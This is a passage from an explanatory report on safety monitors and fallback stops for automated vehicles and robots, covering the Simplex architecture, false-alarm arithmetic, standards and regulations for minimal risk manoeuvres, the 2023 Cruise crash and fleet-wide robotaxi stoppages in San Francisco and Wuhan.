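A monitor in *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) did much better. It tracks objects over time and checks them against explicit rules. For example, it raises an alarm if a nearby pedestrian disappears from the network's output without leaving the monitored area. It caught 29 of 31 silent failures and raised no false alarms in 100 normal runs. However, 100 runs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 3.6% per run, and the pedestrian rule cannot help if the network never detected the person.

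### The Simplex architecture

All these monitors need something safe to switch to. The Simplex architecture, pioneered by the computer scientist Lui Sha, provides it by pairing a controller that nobody has to trust with a simple one that engineers have verified. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to let engineers test new controllers on safety-critical systems. It works as follows:

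1. A high-performance controller, often a learned one, proposes an action.
2. A monitor checks whether the backup could still keep the machine safe if the machine carried out this action until the next check.
3. If the answer is yes, the machine carries it out.
4. If the answer is no, a switching rule gives control to the backup.
5. Once the machine is safe and stable again, the rule can return control to the high-performance controller, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes for mobile robots.

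The switch has to happen while the backup can still recover, which is earlier than one might expect. Suppose a car drives at *v* = 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, and the backup simply brakes at *b* = 5 m/s². The braking distance is 40 m, so the obvious rule is to switch when the obstacle is 40 m away. But the monitor checks the distance only every 0.1 s, the brakes take another 0.2 s to act, and in the meantime the untrusted controller may be accelerating at *a* = 2 m/s². With *δ* = 0.3 s for the total delay, the car may continue only if its distance *x* from the obstacle satisfies

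*x* ≥ *vδ* + ½*aδ*² + (*v* + *aδ*)²/(2*b*).

This is the RSS formula with a front car that is already stationary. It gives 6 + 0.09 + 42.4 ≈ 48.5 m.

If the obstacle is 50 m away at one check, the car may continue. At the next check, the car is travelling at 20.2 m/s and the obstacle is 48 m away. That is less than the 49.4 m now required, so the backup takes over, and the car stops with about 1.5 m to spare. The obvious rule would allow a car 40.5 m from the obstacle to continue, and the car would hit the obstacle at about 9 m/s (32 km/h) even if the backup worked perfectly.

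On a wet road where the backup can brake at only 3 m/s², the required distance grows to 77 m. If engineers choose the rule for a wet road, the backup takes over far too early on a dry one. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by calculating, during operation, the states from which the backup can recover under current conditions. The system can also choose among several backups. The high-performance controller gets more freedom when engineers can prove that more states are recoverable.

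Like RSS, the example assumes the distance to the obstacle is known, so it depends on perception that does not miss the obstacle. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier design, Perception Simplex, that uses a separate lidar detector based on geometry rather than learning. Its developers proved that the detector finds any obstacle at distance *x* whose height is at least *kx* + *c*, where *k* and *c* depend on the sensor and the algorithm. With the illustrative values *k* = 0.01 and *c* = 0.2 m, it is guaranteed to detect a 0.6 m tall obstacle only within 40 m. The car in the example could then drive at just under 18 m/s at most.

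The proof assumes that the sensors and brakes work and that obstacles are stationary or moving away, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian who steps into the road. The detector cannot identify an object or its lane, and its only response is a full stop, so it may stop the car for an obstacle in the next lane.

In aviation, the same approach is called run-time assurance. ASTM F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), presents it as an alternative to design-time assurance, in which engineers show before any flight that the software meets its safety requirements. The standard covers how to set the safe boundaries and how to determine which behaviour the monitors cover. It still requires design assurance for the monitoring and backup components, so engineers have to prove that a few simple functions are safe instead of proving it for a complex one.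 Auto GCAS, which pulls fighter jets away from the ground, shows that this can work. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, some of them from Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration, discuss the revision that led to the 2021 edition from an earlier one whose title covered only unmanned aircraft.

### Why most trips may be needless

Even a good monitor produces mostly false trips if real hazards are rare. Let *p* be the probability of a real hazard in any given minute, *d* the probability that the monitor detects it, and *f* the probability of a false alarm in a safe minute. By Bayes' rule, the share of trips that are genuine is

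*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose 1,000 robotaxis each drive ten hours a day, or 600,000 minutes in total. A real hazard occurs once every 100,000 minutes, or six times a day across the fleet. The monitor detects 99% of hazards and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of safe minutes. The fleet then makes about 6 genuine stops and 600 needless ones every day, so 99% of stops are needless. Each car stops needlessly about once every 17 hours of driving. To reduce the needless share to half, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate by a factor of about 100.

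A monitor can be worth using even if 99% of its stops are needless, because the consequences matter too. In a lift, preventing one serious accident justifies 100 needless stops. On a motorway, it doesn't if more than one in 100 needless stops causes an equally bad crash. This is a reason to slow the car down on a weak signal and stop it only on a strong one.

Requiring two monitors to agree also reduces false trips, especially if their errors are independent. If the fleet's cars had a second, equally good monitor whose errors were unrelated to the first's, false trips would fall from 600 a day to fewer than one, and the cars would still catch 98% of hazards. If the second monitor repeated half of the first one's false alarms because the same shadows triggered both, 300 a day would remain. Waiting for confirmation in later frames, as the golf cart's developers proposed, adds latency.

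Perception monitors are much worse than the one in this example. When set to catch 80% of frames with a missed object, the monitor that Yatbaz and colleagues built would flag about 547 of every 1,000 frames, and 425 of those alarms would be false. At two frames per second, the rate in their data, a car would get more than one alarm every second and could not stop for each of them.

### AI in the stop path

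In the systems described so far, a conventional component guards a learned one. Making the stop itself depend on a learned component is more controversial. This is done mainly to detect people.

The case for using learned perception to trigger a stop is that conventional sensors cannot distinguish people from other objects. A laser scanner on a warehouse robot can detect something 2 m ahead, but it gets similar readings from a worker's legs and a trolley. If the robot stops for everything, it barely moves in a busy aisle, and staff may be tempted to bypass the scanner. If engineers shrink the protected area, the robot may stop too late to avoid hitting a person. Only learned perception currently recognises people reliably among clutter, including those who are crouching or half hidden behind a shelf. NVIDIA argues that traditional safety methods no longer work once robots leave their cages,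 and reports that Agility, the maker of the humanoid robot Digit, is building NVIDIA's computer and safety software into its system for detecting people. NVIDIA profits from this argument, but simple scanners do have these limits.

The case against relying on such a detector is that nobody can yet show it fails rarely enough. A common target for robot safety functions, expressed as an integrity level, is less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. If a detector runs for *n* hours without a dangerous failure, one can be 95% confident that its rate of such failures is below about 3/*n* per hour, so meeting the target requires about three million hours without one. A thousand robots working around the clock would take about four months to accumulate those hours, or more than three years for a target ten times stricter. The hours count only if the robots met people in all the situations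 that matter, and the count may have to start again if the network is retrained. Engineers can support the figures for a relay or a simple circuit by analysing how it can fail, but no comparable analysis exists for a large network.

Learned detectors also fail in ways that are hard to predict. In the golf cart tests, the network often classified a panel with a picture of a car as a bed, apparently because of the white space around the car. The detector that Zimmermann and colleagues studied missed more than a third of the people in everyday photographs. An industrial detector at close range should do far better, but its miss rate would have to be several orders of magnitude lower.

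The objection is much weaker when the network can only add stops or slowdowns. If a scanner always stops the robot 1 m from any object, and a network also slows it down when it detects a person 5 m away, the scanner still protects people if the network fails. Robots would be much more productive if the network could override the scanner when it identifies an object as a trolley, but then one mistake could injure someone.

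Bansal and colleagues propose a limited version of it, in which their safety layer uses a network's lane detection to avoid braking fully for obstacles in other lanes. They prove that this preserves the guarantee against missed obstacles if lane detection works and is independent of the network's obstacle detection. They say the two are independent in the network used in their tests, but that seems doubtful because one end-to-end network produces both outputs, and a single fault could affect both.

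They also state that safety certification standards prohibit unverifiable learned outputs in the safety layer. Newer documents are more open to AI. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), better known as TR 5469, describes the risks and available methods for three uses of AI. The AI can carry out a safety function itself, as in a stop triggered by a person detector. A conventional safety function can guard equipment controlled by AI, as in Simplex. Or engineers can use AI to design a safety function. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives information and advice but sets no requirements.

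Its successor, TS 22440, is a technical specification, which can set requirements. The series keeps the three uses and adds general considerations on how security threats can affect safety. Part 1 is titled "Requirements", Part 2 offers guidance and Part 3 gives examples. The series was still in development in 2026. The comment period for the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April. In June, NVIDIA, which says it has a leading role in the work, called TS 22440 an "emerging standard".

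ISO published *Road vehicles* (ISO/PAS 8800) in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which requires less agreement among ISO's members than a full international standard. It applies to safety-related systems that use AI in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. It covers hardware faults, systematic errors and "output insufficiencies", which include a neural network's wrong outputs when nothing has broken. The committee draft set out a framework for deriving safety requirements, checking the quality and completeness of data, and limiting failures through the system's architecture. ISO also wanted developers to gather evidence for an argument that the whole system is safe. A later draft included sections on designing thresholds and on examples of architectural measures.

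## How automated road vehicles carry out a minimal-risk stop

When a monitor detects a problem that prevents an automated car from continuing, the car needs a place to stop and a way to get there. It usually first asks someone on board who can drive to take over. If nobody can, or nobody responds, it carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre.

### From the first warning to standstill

UN Regulation 157, which took effect in 2021, was the first binding international rule to set out this sequence. It covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads while the driver does something else. It originally limited them to 60 km/h, but since 2023 it has allowed up to 130 km/h and automatic lane changes.

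Suppose such a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) in the middle lane of a three-lane motorway when one of its forward sensors fails. The other sensors are good enough for the car to keep driving for a short time. Under Regulation 157, the manoeuvre then goes as follows:

1. The car asks the driver to take over, using a visual signal together with a sound or a vibration. It keeps driving in the meantime, and after 4 seconds at most it must make the warning more insistent.
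2. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car starts to stop, at the earliest 10 seconds after the request.
3. It switches on its hazard lights and slows down, normally by no more than 4 m/s². The driver can still take over.
4. At standstill, the system switches itself off. The hazard lights stay on until someone turns them off, and the car cannot move away without manual input.
5. The driver cannot use the system again until the next time the engine starts.

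Under the regulation, the car must wait at least 10 seconds for the driver to take over before it starts to stop, though people often describe this minimum as the driver's deadline. A manufacturer can allow more time, and a driver who has been watching a film may need it to make sense of the traffic. After a severe failure of the vehicle or the driving system, the car may start to stop immediately. The braking limit of 4 m/s² gives following drivers time to react, but the car may exceed it for a moment to rouse the driver, or for longer after a severe failure.

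The car in the example can stop in its lane or try to reach the hard shoulder. The table compares these options, assuming that the car slows to 20 m/s at a gentle 2 m/s² before it changes lanes and that each of the two lane changes takes 5 seconds.

| Stage | In-lane stop | Road-shoulder stop |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the driver | 10 s, 300 m | 10 s, 300 m |
| Slowing to 20 m/s | none | 5 s, 125 m |
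| Changing lanes twice | none | 10 s, 200 m |
| Braking to standstill at 4 m/s² | 7.5 s, 112.5 m | 5 s, 50 m |
| Total | 17.5 s, 412.5 m | 30 s, 675 m |

The shoulder is usually a much better place to stop than a traffic lane. But to get there, the car needs working steering and a view of the traffic beside and behind it for almost twice as long, and a lorry may be in the way or there may be no shoulder.

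The Stanford Center for Internet and Society explains that a minimal risk condition also includes what the vehicle does after coming to a stop. Hydraulic brakes hold a car only while they keep their pressure, so the car should also apply its parking brake, which locks mechanically and needs no power to stay on. On a 5% slope, an unbraked car would roll about 20 m in ten seconds.

### Straight, in-lane and road-shoulder stops

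ISO 23793-1, *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), divides the stopping manoeuvres that light vehicles at Levels 3 to 5 can perform into stops in a traffic lane and stops on the road shoulder. The two simplest types end in a traffic lane.

| Stop | What the car does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Straight stop (type 1) | Brakes without steering along the lane | Working brakes and a stable car |
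| In-lane stop (type 2) | Brakes and steers to stay in its lane | Steering and knowledge of the lane's position as well |
| Road-shoulder stop | Leaves the lane and stops beside it | A usable shoulder and a view to the side and behind as well |

A straight stop is risky on a bend because the vehicle can leave its lane. On a motorway curve with a radius of 1,000 m, a car that brakes in a straight line from 30 m/s at 4 m/s² ends up about 6 m to the side of its lane's path. If it started with 0.9 m to spare on each side, it crosses the lane marking after about 42 m, still travelling at roughly 24 m/s (85 km/h). From 10 m/s on the same curve, it drifts only 8 cm. The straight stop therefore suits slow vehicles, or cars that can no longer steer. The standard sets speed requirements for both lane stops.

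The car chooses a type of stop according to its own condition and the surrounding traffic. ISO gives principles for this choice but no algorithm. A sensible algorithm would start with the best stop available and rule it out if the car lacks something that stop requires. If a side sensor had failed, the car in the example could no longer check the slow lane and would have to stop in its own lane. The standard also allows the car to change the type of stop during the manoeuvre, as it might have to if the sensor failed on the way to the shoulder.

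ISO describes the aim as stopping in the "safest achievable way", which is usually gentler than stopping as fast as possible. The car may break traffic rules if that reduces the risk, for example by stopping in a lane. Once the manoeuvre has begun, the driving system cannot return to normal operation on its own. Otherwise, a loose connection that fails and recovers every few seconds would make the car repeatedly start and abandon its stop. The restriction doesn't apply to a car that pauses until conditions improve, provided it has stayed within its operational design domain and can still drive.

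ISO distinguishes the minimal risk manoeuvre from two other functions that can stop the car. Collision avoidance, such as automatic emergency braking, reacts to an object on the road and keeps running during the manoeuvre. A failure mitigation strategy, the vehicle's own response when the driving system is not working, brings the car to a controlled stop in its path. The hydraulic brake that Beyerer and colleagues built is closer to a failure mitigation strategy than to a minimal risk manoeuvre.

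Failure mitigation and minimal risk manoeuvres partly overlap. ISO lists a Level 3 driver's failure to take over as a reason to start a minimal risk manoeuvre, but the definition of failure mitigation that it adopts from SAE also covers a prolonged failure of that driver to respond. A sleeping driver could therefore trigger either function. Failure mitigation stops the car in its path, while a minimal risk manoeuvre may end on the shoulder.

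Part 1 sets requirements and tests only for the straight stop and the in-lane stop, not for the road-shoulder stop. For each, it covers the car's speed, obstacle detection, control of acceleration and steering, and stopping place. A basic function test checks the manoeuvre itself, and a second test checks that a person can take over while it is under way.

The standard also does not cover how the car detects a failure and decides to start the manoeuvre. ISO says this is because many events can trigger the manoeuvre and the industry has not agreed how to classify them. A car could therefore pass both tests and still keep driving with a blinded camera. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding.

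### Brakes, steering and power that survive a fault

In an ordinary car, the driver is the backup for most of these systems. If the power steering fails, the driver can still turn the wheels through the steering shaft, and if the brake booster fails, a hard push on the pedal still slows the car. Neither backup works if the driver is asleep or the car has no driver. The car must then be able to brake and steer by itself for the whole manoeuvre, which took 30 seconds in the example with the shoulder, so its brakes, steering and power supply have to be fail-operational.

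Engineers commonly install two brake units that can each build up pressure. For steering, they can use a motor with two sets of windings, each with its own controller. The two halves of each system need separate power supplies, with a switch between them that opens if one side short-circuits. Otherwise a single damaged cable could disable both brake units.

Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system that Mercedes-Benz began selling in Germany in 2022, follows this pattern. Germany's vehicle authority had approved it under Regulation 157 in December 2021, initially for speeds up to 60 km/h. Mercedes-Benz duplicated the brakes, steering and on-board power supply so the car remains controllable if one of them fails while the driver is taking over. If the driver doesn't respond within 10 seconds, the car brakes to a standstill with its hazard lights on. It then places an emergency call and unlocks the doors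 so helpers can get in.

A driverless car also needs a backup for its main computer, because it has no driver to take over if that computer fails. Waymo's robotaxis carry a second computer that runs in the background and can bring the car to a safe stop.

The second brake unit has to work only for the short time between the first unit's failure and standstill. If such a unit fails once in 100,000 hours on average, the chance that it fails in a given 30 seconds is about one in 12 million. An earlier, unnoticed failure is far more likely. If the car tested the unit only once every 500 hours of driving, the chance that it was already broken when needed would average about one in 400, which is 30,000 times higher. Testing it before every trip removes most of that risk. Neither figure includes events that disable both units together.

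The backup can be weaker than the main system. A brake unit that decelerates the car at only 4 m/s² is strong enough for a normal minimal risk manoeuvre, and Stolte and colleagues would call such a system fail-degraded. But the car might meet a stationary lorry while it waits for the driver to respond, and it would then need about 112 m to stop from 30 m/s instead of 56 m. A car that has lost its stronger brake should therefore slow down at once, even if it still gives the driver the full 10 seconds.

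### What the legal definitions require

The rules differ on what the car has to achieve, which makes the engineering harder to judge. SAE J3016 and ISO 23793-1 both define a minimal risk condition as a stable stop intended to reduce the risk of a crash. Regulation 157 defines only the minimal risk manoeuvre, as an automatic procedure aimed at minimising risks in traffic.

The EU has separate rules for fully automated vehicles, which need no driver to supervise them or take over. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped state that "reduces the risk of a crash". Taken literally, this is stricter than SAE's definition, because the stop must actually reduce the risk, not just be intended to. The EU definition of the manoeuvre goes further, because it describes the stopped condition as "safe".

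None of these definitions specifies the baseline against which a stop must reduce risk. Stopping in a traffic lane is almost always safer than driving blind at 108 km/h, but rarely safer than reaching the shoulder. The definitions therefore do little to settle whether a car that could have reached the shoulder was allowed to stop in its lane.

Britain's standards body, BSI, weakened its definition of a minimal risk condition in 2020. The January version of its vocabulary described a state in which the likelihood of a collision is "minimised". BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020) records that by June the definition required only a stable, stopped condition intended to reduce the risk.

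The UN changed the term to "mitigated risk condition" in 2026. The new term is more accurate, since a car with a failed sensor cannot rule out that another stop would have been safer. Drafters were still making the change shortly before the vote. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists amendments from May that replaced a remaining "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition".

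| Text | Stopped condition | Role of a person while the car is moving |
|---|---|---|
| SAE J3016 | Stable and stopped, intended to reduce crash risk | Takes over at Level 3; not needed at Levels 4 and 5 |
| UN Regulation 157 | Standstill at the end of a manoeuvre that aims to minimise risk | Driver has at least 10 s before the car starts to stop, except after a severe failure |
| EU 2022/1426, as first adopted | Stable and stopped, with reduced crash risk | No takeover while moving |
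| UN GTR 26 and Regulation 185 | "Mitigated risk condition" | Depends on whether the feature has a fallback user |

### The UN rules of 2026

In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted two closely related regulations for automated driving systems of all kinds, because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under the 1958 Agreement, in which countries approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under the 1998 Agreement, which includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

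This also explains why people have given conflicting dates for when the new rules take effect, including about a month after the vote and January 2027. The later date is right for Regulation 185. According to the notice that the United Nations (2026) sent to governments on 30 July, the regulation will be adopted and enter into force six months later, on about 30 January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of the treaty's parties object. It will not bind a country from that date if the country has objected or given notice that it will not begin applying the regulation then.

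The GTR has no comparable date. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that the vote formally establishes a GTR, and each party is then expected to start incorporating some or all of it into its own rules. A party that finds it cannot do so must explain why in writing. The June vote therefore did not change what carmakers must do in the United States.

The new rules distinguish two types of automated driving feature. An ADSF-1 feature has a fallback user, a person who must be ready to take over, like the driver in the motorway example. An ADSF-2 feature does not rely on a fallback user, even if someone in the car could drive.

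For ADSF-1, the draft GTR that NHTSA put out for comment in January 2026 required the car to check continuously whether the fallback user was awake and correctly seated. A car that detects a sleeping user could start looking for a stopping place sooner. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) supports the principle but wants clearer definitions. It reads "correctly seated" as neither reclined nor too far from the controls, and warns that current monitoring systems can work poorly when the user wears glasses or the lighting changes. It also raises privacy concerns about the monitoring.

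Asking a person to take over helps only if they can tell what is happening. Under draft guidance on the UN rules, the car should therefore show the necessary information continuously, for instance through ambient lighting, warning symbols or a change of colour on the dashboard.

The rules for ADSF-2 caused more disagreement. In April 2026, SAE objected to draft guidance that would let these features meet a lower standard for the stopped condition. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises SAE's proposal, which would require both types of feature, after leaving their operational design domain, to aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules. SAE has a good case, because a car with no driver to take over needs a good stopping place at least as much as one with a driver.

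Four days later, a paper from the working group said the experts had not fully explored how the two types would differ in their fallbacks. They recommended leaving a related explanation out of the guidance until the next phase of work rather than speculating. This postponed the wider question and did not clearly answer SAE's objection.

According to a further proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the rules set out when a mitigated risk condition is necessary, but not how the car must reach it or what the end state must be. The proposal would fill part of this gap with examples. Under the proposal, the car would be expected to be fully stopped with its parking brake on, possibly with its hazard lights flashing. It could stop in its lane, on the shoulder, off the motorway or in the nearest parking space, depending on the situation and on which of its systems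 still work.

These examples cover nearly the whole range from bad stops to good ones. Another SAE paper, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), notes that the regulation does not define an unsafe stopping location. Manufacturers must report when a car fails to reach a minimal-risk condition when necessary, but on SAE's reading they need not report a car that reaches one in a dangerous place.

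A more general rule may partly determine where an automated vehicle should stop. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the system must be free of unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. A careful driver with a failing headlight would not stop in the fast lane with an empty shoulder 200 m ahead, so an automated car that did would seem to fall short. The carmakers' alliance replies that nobody has defined the human baseline or how to measure a system against it. This is a serious problem in borderline cases, such as whether to cross two busy lanes with one side sensor missing, but much less so in obvious ones.

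The alliance also objected to the draft's requirement that a car remain stationary after a collision unless a road safety agent, such as a police officer, directs it otherwise. In parts of the United States, help can take a long time to arrive, and the car might be stopped in traffic until then.

Unlike Regulation 157, the new UN rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety argument and on monitoring after sale than on fixed tests with pass marks. This suits the range of vehicles they cover. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) notes that the rules apply to cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. For example, a 10-second takeover time would make no sense for a bus without a driver's seat. A drawback of this approach is that two approved vehicles may respond quite differently to the same failure.

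### Who else may stop or move the car

Under the EU rules, an on-board operator, or a remote one if it is safe, may ask the driving system to start a minimal risk manoeuvre. After the stop, the same person may ask it to move to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h, using whatever functions still work. At that speed, a car can clear a 50 m junction in 30 seconds. The driving system remains in control throughout, so this option is unavailable if the system itself has failed.

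Some of the vehicles these rules cover also have a driver's seat, and these may switch between manual and automated driving only at standstill. An amendment to the regulation took effect on 24 March 2026. ERTICO's *New EU rules for automated valet parking* (2026) describes the amendment's main purpose as preparing cars that park themselves for the mass market. According to the amendment's preamble, which Europalov reproduces, several definitions also had to change to fit the UN framework, so some details of the 2022 wording may be out of date.

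In June 2026, the US regulator NHTSA proposed changing its brake standard to allow cars built only for automated driving to omit manual brake controls. The agency expects manufacturers to give passengers some way to stop the car, but the proposal doesn't prescribe one.

A manufacturer could connect a passenger's button directly to the brakes. The button would then work even if the driving system had failed, but a frightened passenger could use it to stop the car in a fast lane. If the button instead asks the driving system for a minimal risk manoeuvre, as the EU's operators do, the car can choose a better place to stop, but the button won't work if the driving system has failed. A design could combine the two by sending the request to the driving system first and applying the brakes only if the system doesn't respond within a second or so. NHTSA leaves the choice open, so manufacturers can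 try such designs, but the same button may then do different things in different cars.

Britain has so far approached fallback mainly through general standards and liability. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The 2026 draft principles must serve this aim, which resembles the UN's general rule and raises the same measurement problem. The Act also gives the person who must be ready to take over immunity from prosecution for how the car drives itself. That immunity can end when the time for taking over runs out, so someone who sleeps through the request may be liable again while the car is still stopping.

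China's national standard, GB 44721:2026, is more specific about where the vehicle should go. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the government published it on 30 July 2026, and that it applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. It covers Level 3 and Level 4 systems in cars, buses and lorries. China's delegate at the UN had said the national rules were based on the draft GTR, with additional and more detailed provisions.

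A Level 3 system must be able to change lanes during its minimal risk manoeuvre. It must aim to stop safely at the roadside without obstructing traffic, but may stop in its current lane if a severe failure makes reaching the roadside unsafe. It must switch on the hazard lights and let the fallback user intervene. As under Regulation 157, the driver can reactivate the system only after restarting the vehicle. A Level 4 system can stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its lane, depending on how severe the failure is.

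The UN's definitions leave this order of preference open. A car that stops in its lane when its steering works and the shoulder beside it is empty would fail the Chinese rule, even if it is stable, stationary and flashing its hazard lights. The exception for severe failures is unavoidable, but its effect depends on the car's design. If a car has only one steering motor, more of its failures will count as severe, and it will stop in traffic more often.

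## When the stopped vehicle is itself the danger

A rule that sends a failing car to the roadside is safe only if the car can get there without hurting anyone. On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then drove towards the roadside with her underneath.

### The Cruise crash, second by second

The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the crash for Cruise, which filed the partly redacted analysis with California's utilities commission (Cruise, 2024). The robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan had set off side by side at a green light. On the far side of the junction, a pedestrian was crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal. The times below count from when the robotaxi hit her.

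| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 s | The pedestrian steps into the crosswalk, in the robotaxi's lane. |
| −5.3 s | She leaves that lane for the Nissan's. The robotaxi is still speeding up. |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph (35 km/h) without braking. |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet (6.6 m) ahead of it. |
| −0.25 s | The robotaxi's software orders braking and steering because something occupies the space ahead. |
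| 0 s | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h). |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 s | The robotaxi stops. |
| 1.83 s | It moves off again to pull over, dragging her. |
| 3.8 s | Her body resists the car's motion, and traction control activates. |
| 5.8 s | Mismatched wheel speeds put the car into a "degraded state", which orders a stop. |
| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest about 20 feet (6 m) beyond its first stop. |

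The first stop lasted about a twentieth of a second. If the car had stayed there, the pedestrian would still have had severe injuries, but it would not have dragged her.

The Cruise software's response to a collision depended partly on what the car had hit and where. It treated everything other than a motor vehicle or similarly large object as a vulnerable person, so it made no difference here that the software had lost track of her as a pedestrian. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but the software recorded a side impact, which triggered a milder "outermost lane stop", in which the car moves out of active traffic before it parks.

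The software estimated the location of the impact from the positions of objects it had tracked just before contact. At that moment, the lidar sensors could detect little of the pedestrian except one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, and the software placed her beside the car. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre allowed it to stop, but a second error, a mislabelled edge of that lane in its map, then set it moving.

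The decision to pull forward relied on the false assumption that a person's last tracked position before an impact shows where that person is afterwards. If the pedestrian had been beside the car, pulling forward might have been reasonable, but other evidence indicated that she was not. The front wheel had run over something and triggered the anti-lock brakes, and a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them, and the car could move without checking that the space under it was clear.

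Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so the crash was a case of functional insufficiency. The monitor that finally stopped the car was comparing wheel speeds, not checking for a person. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) states that the car might otherwise have dragged the pedestrian up to 100 feet.

Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, also argues that the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent calculated that the car had to request braking at least 0.78 seconds before it hit her, which is when she landed in its lane, and no real perception system reacts instantly. But the car's camera had recorded the Nissan hitting her 2.9 seconds before the car did. If the car had treated that as a reason to brake, it would have had about two seconds to request braking in time. Exponent says in its summary that the collision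 may have been unavoidable even then, which is hard to reconcile with its 0.78-second figure.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. In its order, the department said that the pull-over "increased the risk of, and may have caused, further injury", and that Cruise had failed to disclose it. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November.

Koopman's main recommendation is that a car should not move after a collision until it knows where every vulnerable person is, including anyone underneath, and that a brief wait for remote staff is worth the blocked lane. American carmakers objected to the draft UN requirement that a car stay put after a collision, but it would have kept this car at its first stop. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have designed the quick pull-over in response to complaints about its robotaxis blocking streets. Blocked streets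 are a real problem, as two later events showed on a larger scale.

### When a whole fleet stops

On 20 December 2025, a substation failure cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo robotaxis stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing. At one point 130,000 customers had no power, according to Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Waymo had hundreds of cars in the city, but there seems to be no reliable count of how many stalled. *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025) reports that the cars blocked major roads and, according to at least one city official, impeded emergency vehicles.

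The cars were still working. Waymo programs them to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes asks for confirmation before it proceeds. Waymo said in a statement quoted by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) that these requests surged and created a backlog, so some cars had to wait for an answer.

Such a backlog can form quickly. Suppose a company runs 500 cars, each car needs help once every two hours of driving, and each request takes a member of staff one minute. Twenty staff can answer 1,200 requests an hour. The fleet makes about 250, so only about four cars are waiting at any moment. In a blackout, each car needs help every 15 minutes of driving, eight times as often. If all 500 kept driving, they would make 2,000 requests an hour, more than the staff can answer. The system settles with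 300 cars driving and 200 stopped for about ten minutes at a time, roughly fifty times as many stopped cars as before.

Doubling the staff or halving the number of requests would nearly clear the queue in this example. Waymo's longer-term remedy seems to be to reduce requests. Smart Cities Dive reports that the company is updating the whole fleet to give cars more context about regional power cuts, which should let them cross more junctions without sending a request. On the night itself, Waymo had its cars pull over and park, then brought them back to depots in waves. Mission Local (2025) reports that shortly after 7 p.m. the company announced it was suspending service, and that its fleet was back on the roads by Sunday afternoon.

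Stanford CIS noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and remote staff handle each car separately.

On 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese company Baidu, began stopping in Wuhan at 8:57 p.m. because a suspected system failure triggered safety stops (Caixin Global, 2026). The service had more than 1,000 cars in the city. A traffic police officer said at least 100 were affected (Reuters, 2026), which suggests that roughly a tenth of the fleet stopped, and possibly more.

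Some cars stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, and Gioino (2026) reports that passengers were trapped for up to two hours. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. In City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*, one man said that lorries were speeding past on both sides of his car. The emergency line on the car's screen repeatedly hung up on him. Police and transport officers went to the cars with Apollo Go staff. The police reported no injuries, but *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions online videos of stopped cars being hit from behind.

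The police were still investigating the cause the next day, so it is too early to say which part failed or whether Baidu has fixed it. But if the early account is right, each car may have followed its fallback procedure correctly. A second computer or brake unit in every car would not have helped if all the cars depended on the same failed service. Recovery also takes longer when many cars stop together. Ten crews that need half an hour per car would take five hours to clear 100 cars, even without traffic delays.

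### What remote operators can and cannot do

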